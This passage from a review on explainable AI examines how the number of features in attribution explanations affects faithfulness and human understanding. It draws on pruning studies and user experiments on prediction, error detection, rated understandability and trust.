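Pruning can also mean deleting a network's parameters, which changes the model. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) distinguishes this from methods that only make explanations sparser. LRP can serve both purposes. To shrink a model, researchers sum relevance over many inputs and remove the parts that rarely matter. Pruned LRP excludes different units for each input without changing the network.

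In the traffic sign study, deleting 10% to 20% of the parameters after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found a larger effect when they repeatedly deleted the smallest parameters of a ResNet-18 and retrained the rest. The attributions were sparsest with about 10% of the parameters removed for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients. Accuracy fell only from 84.2% for the full network to 84.0% with 70% of the parameters removed.

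Faithfulness peaked at a different level of pruning than sparsity did. For integrated gradients, it was largely unchanged when up to 20% of the parameters were removed and improved most when 50% to 70% were removed. Choosing the network with the sparsest explanations would therefore not have given the most faithful ones.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Pruned LRP and truncation make an explanation sparser but don't change how much the omitted features affect the prediction. Retraining may make the model rely less on features with negligible weights, but this needs testing, since a feature with a small gradient can still matter in combination with others. One test is to remove those features and check whether the output changes.

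Retraining also cannot shorten the explanation of a decision the old model already made. If a bank rejected an applicant partly because of home ownership, a new model that does not use home ownership does not change the reason for that rejection.

A comparison of explanation methods should therefore use the same model for all of them. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues found integrated gradients sparser than plain gradients on both the ordinary model (0.61 against 0.49) and the adversarially trained one (0.71 against 0.68). Comparing integrated gradients on the ordinary model with plain gradients on the adversarially trained one would reverse the order (0.61 against 0.68).

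Likewise, a comparison of models should use the same explanation method for every model. Going from plain gradients on the ordinary model to integrated gradients on the adversarially trained one raises the Gini index by 0.22, but adversarial training alone raises it by 0.19 for plain gradients and 0.10 for integrated gradients.

The resolution should stay the same too. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compared CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with adversarially robust versions of it. When the researchers grouped pixels into larger blocks, the Gini index stayed fairly stable for CLIP but changed more for the robust versions, so how much the models differed depended on the block size.

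Settings such as p and K affect sparsity even when the model and resolution are the same. It is therefore more informative to truncate every method's explanation to the same k features and compare how faithful the truncated explanations are, preferably for several values of k.

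## Experiments on whether people understand shorter explanations better

Cutting every explanation to the same k features allows methods to be compared but doesn't show which k suits readers. The preference for short lists rests on the assumption that people understand them better, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) makes the same assumption about heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels. Experiments can test this assumption, but "understanding" covers several abilities. For example, a loan officer might read three weights quickly and still miss that the model has made a mistake.

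Most of the experiments that varied length used whole models or sets of rules. Only a few used local attributions.

### Predicting what a model will do

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first two, everyone who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some participants the model used only two of them, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight. Some people in each group saw the model's coefficients, while the rest saw only its predictions. The two-feature model was

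price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

so an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet came to $840,000. The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price.

Participants guessed the price the model would predict before seeing it. Those who saw two coefficients guessed best. Judging by the published test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, which is a large effect. The difference was about 1.0 standard deviations in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels. People who saw all eight coefficients guessed worse than people who saw none.

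This is good evidence that fewer terms make a linear model easier to predict, but it only partly applies to attribution vectors. Participants had to multiply each coefficient by a feature's value and add the results to predict a price, whereas the weights in an attribution vector often only need to be added. The two-feature model also ignored the other six features, but cutting a model's attribution vector to two weights doesn't stop the model from using other features.

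*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use attributions from LIME and SHAP. Participants predicted the output of classifiers for wine quality, forest type and income, each with five features. Twenty students first described their reasoning aloud. When they saw signed weights, they added up the bars for each label. They often looked only at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when the two sides were nearly equal.

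Small weights can matter when the large ones nearly cancel out. Suppose the weights are +0.40, −0.35, −0.04 and −0.03. The first two add up to +0.05, but all four add up to −0.02, so a reader who sees only the first two would predict the wrong label. A reader who sees every weight can still ignore the small ones when the large ones clearly agree.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 people online and fitted simulated readers to those predictions. They varied the number of features, from one to nine, only for the simulated readers. On the wine data, more features lowered the simulated readers' accuracy when they had no explanation but raised it when they had signed weights. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on people.

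This result may be partly built into their model. A simulated reader with signed weights adds up all of them, and in the model a ninth weight is no more tiring or easier to overlook than a second. Adding up a complete set of signed weights also nearly gives the answer, so a correct prediction does not prove that someone understands the classifier. The real participants did learn something, though, since those who had trained with explanations generally predicted better on later cases without them than people who had never seen any.

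### Following predictions and catching mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output might help people decide when to rely on it. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the model's price for each apartment, then asked for their own estimate. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better to follow it. But participants who saw two coefficients stayed no closer to the model's predictions than those who had the eight-feature model without coefficients.

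The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly. This comparison varies both the number of features and whether people see the coefficients, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

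To test whether people catch a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, because each bathroom added $350,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not. The number of features seemed to make little difference.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model, and once again seeing the coefficients made people less likely to correct the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, in which case even two weights were enough to do so. A warning that the apartment was unusual improved people's estimates and removed the significant difference between the groups. The third experiment, where participants estimated the price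 themselves before seeing the model, didn't show the difference either. Drawing attention to the unusual case therefore helped more than shortening the list.

### Choosing the better model

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, varied the length of feature attributions. They showed 796 crowd workers bar charts from pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and participants had to choose which would be more accurate. The correct answer was always the New York model, because the test listings came from New York. The charts showed the top 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features, with weights from SHAP, ridge regression, the Lasso or a random generator.

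The researchers found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. That interval doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. If the estimate is the change in log odds for each added feature, going from one feature to 19 could change a person's accuracy from 50% to anywhere between about 37% and 75%.

The task was also a weak test of length, because most of the explanations barely helped. Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP, 54.2% with the Lasso, 50.9% with ridge regression and 54.8% with random weights. The random-weights score may be above 50% because some participants picked the model with the smaller error on the chart. If people get little from an explanation, changing its length is unlikely to make much difference. Workers in the LIME experiment did much better at a similar task,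 but they all saw six words per explanation, so it didn't compare different lengths.

### Reading time and errors

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of making an explanation more complex. Their explanations were sets of hand-written if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a changed circumstance would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly passing a set of practice questions.

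The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Separate experiments varied how many new concepts the rules introduced and how often conditions recurred. The table gives the estimated increase in response time for correct answers.

| Addition | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

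New concepts had a significant effect in both settings, while repetition had no significant effect in either. Length had a significant effect in only one setting after correction for the number of tests. Increasing the length from 2 lines to 10 added about 8 or 9 seconds. The type of question mattered more, since deciding whether a change would alter the answer took 14 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a recommendation.

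None of these additions significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took more time instead of making more mistakes. Readers in a hurry might make more mistakes with long explanations. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some difficulties.

Adding a new concept slowed participants about as much as adding five or six lines. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions than when they gave it a name. Grouping features into chunks may therefore lower the non-zero count without making an explanation faster to read. For example, a bank could replace three weights for debt ratio, missed payments and open accounts with a single weight for "overborrowing". The count would fall from 3 to 1, but an applicant who first had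 to learn what the term covered might take longer to read the explanation. In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, extra lines slowed people down the most, so new concepts may not always matter more than length.

The times measured with rule sets do not transfer to attribution vectors. Someone reading a rule set has to search for the line that applies, so every extra line adds to the search. With a list of weights sorted by size, readers don't have to search and can stop once the remaining weights look negligible.

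The number of features in an explanation doesn't determine how much text people have to read. *ProfileXAI* (2025) adapts explanations to different kinds of readers by adding a written narrative. In its experiments, Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules, typically used three or four features, while SHAP used about eight. But on one of the two data sets, LIME's explanations were the shortest overall for domain experts and non-technical users.

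### Ratings of understandability

Lage and colleagues found that people rated longer rule sets as harder to use. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), each extra line added 0.05, so going from 2 lines to 10 added about 0.4. Each new concept added about 0.2. The researchers caution that crowd workers may prefer quick tasks because they earn more per hour.

The results differed for very short explanations. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit-risk model that named one, two or three features. Some explanations listed the features that LIME ranked highest, in the form "Because X, the prediction is P". Others described changes that would alter the prediction (counterfactuals), or combined these with changes that would not. These are the approximate shares of positive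 ratings across all types.

| Features named | Understandable | Sufficiently detailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 75% | 35% |
| 2 | Over 80% | 50% |
| 3 | Over 80%, slightly below two features | 60% |

Participants rated the explanations based on LIME alone as more understandable with each added feature. A ranking by non-zero count would put the one-feature explanation first, but participants rated it lowest. Liedeker and colleagues did not test whether people had understood the explanations. They also tried no more than three features, so their results do not show where extra features stop helping.

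Experiments on whole models also give conflicting results. Liedeker and colleagues cite Huysmans and colleagues, who found that larger representations of a model lowered people's accuracy and confidence. Lage and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson, and also Elomaa, as finding that larger models are sometimes more interpretable. When Allahyari and Lavesson surveyed users about models from several algorithms, the users considered decision trees more understandable than rules, so a model's format can matter as well as its size.

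Alex Freitas, a computer scientist, argued in 2014 against using size as the only measure of how comprehensible a model is. Freitas also discussed monotonicity constraints, which require the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases, so that a higher income, for example, could never make a loan less likely. Without such a constraint, a three-weight explanation might show high income counting against an applicant, and a reader could find that harder to understand than six weights that all have the expected sign. Comprehensibility also depends on which features an explanation lists, so *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) considers how understandable features are when choosing which ones a model uses.

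A short explanation can also leave out what people need to understand a system accurately. Lage and colleagues describe a qualitative study of a recommender system in which Kulesza and colleagues found that complete explanations were important for accurate understanding.

### Trust

People may trust a model less once they understand it better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 818 people who were not machine-learning experts. Participants saw loan decisions explained by LIME, SHAP and other tools, and answered questions about which features drove each decision and whether they trusted the model. When the model was biased, participants who understood it better tended to trust it less, largely because they noticed the bias. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations.

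Kaufman and colleagues' results show that lower trust can be the right response to a clear explanation. If researchers scored explanations by trust alone, they could end up preferring ones that hide a model's faults. The study changed the visual design of the explanations rather than the number of features, so it does not show how length affects trust.

Lage and colleagues report that, in a study of a clinical decision support system by Bussone and colleagues, very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short or absent explanations prevented this overreliance but lowered trust. In the apartment experiments, people who saw two coefficients were more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Their estimates did not follow the model more closely, and the difference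 in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

### Which outcomes improve with fewer features

| Outcome | Whole models and rule sets | Feature attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter with fewer lines | No direct test |
| Predicting the output | Better with two visible coefficients than eight | Simulated readers with signed weights did worse with fewer features |
| Catching mistakes | Little or no effect | No direct test |
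| Choosing the better model | No direct test | No detectable effect between 1 and 19 features |
| Rated understandability | Usually better for smaller rule sets, but sometimes better for larger models | One feature rated worse than two or three |
| Trust | Lower with short explanations in a clinical system | No direct test |

Fewer features most clearly help people read faster and better predict a simple model's output, but the evidence for both benefits comes from experiments on whole models or rules. These experiments give no good reason to prefer one non-zero weight to three in an attribution vector. They also do not show that shorter lists help people catch a model's mistakes, which is often why a bank or hospital wants explanations.

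### The count as a screening tool

Counting non-zero weights may be useful even if the count doesn't predict precisely how well people understand an explanation. For example, researchers could use it to discard the least sparse of a dozen methods and test only the rest on people. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, similarly describes parsimony as one of the most common proxies for interpretability, but says that only evaluation with people can measure interpretability itself.

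Screening methods by feature count is reasonable for ruling out very long lists. But always choosing the lower count would keep the one-feature credit explanations and discard those with two or three features, which people found more understandable. It could also discard a method whose explanations would stay faithful when cut to a few features. Comparing all methods at the same few lengths avoids both problems.

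Computed tests can also check whether explanation length affects the results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how much information the top five highlighted features give about which of two behaviours occurred. Repeating the test with three and nine features gave consistent findings, which makes the comparison more robust but does not show which length people would find most useful.

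Researchers can test how closely a computed score tracks understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for correctness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people time series with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The highlights overlapped with the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but there was no drop between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a 15-point difference in the metric did not reliably mean a difference in understanding.

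Their results are also a reason not to replace such tests with ratings. People's ratings correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

A similar experiment on sparsity would keep the model, layout and correctness of the weights the same, and show different groups the top one, three, five, ten or twenty features. It would measure reading time, prediction, error detection, satisfaction and trust separately. The results could show how short an explanation can get before removing more features stops helping, and whether that point is the same for each outcome.
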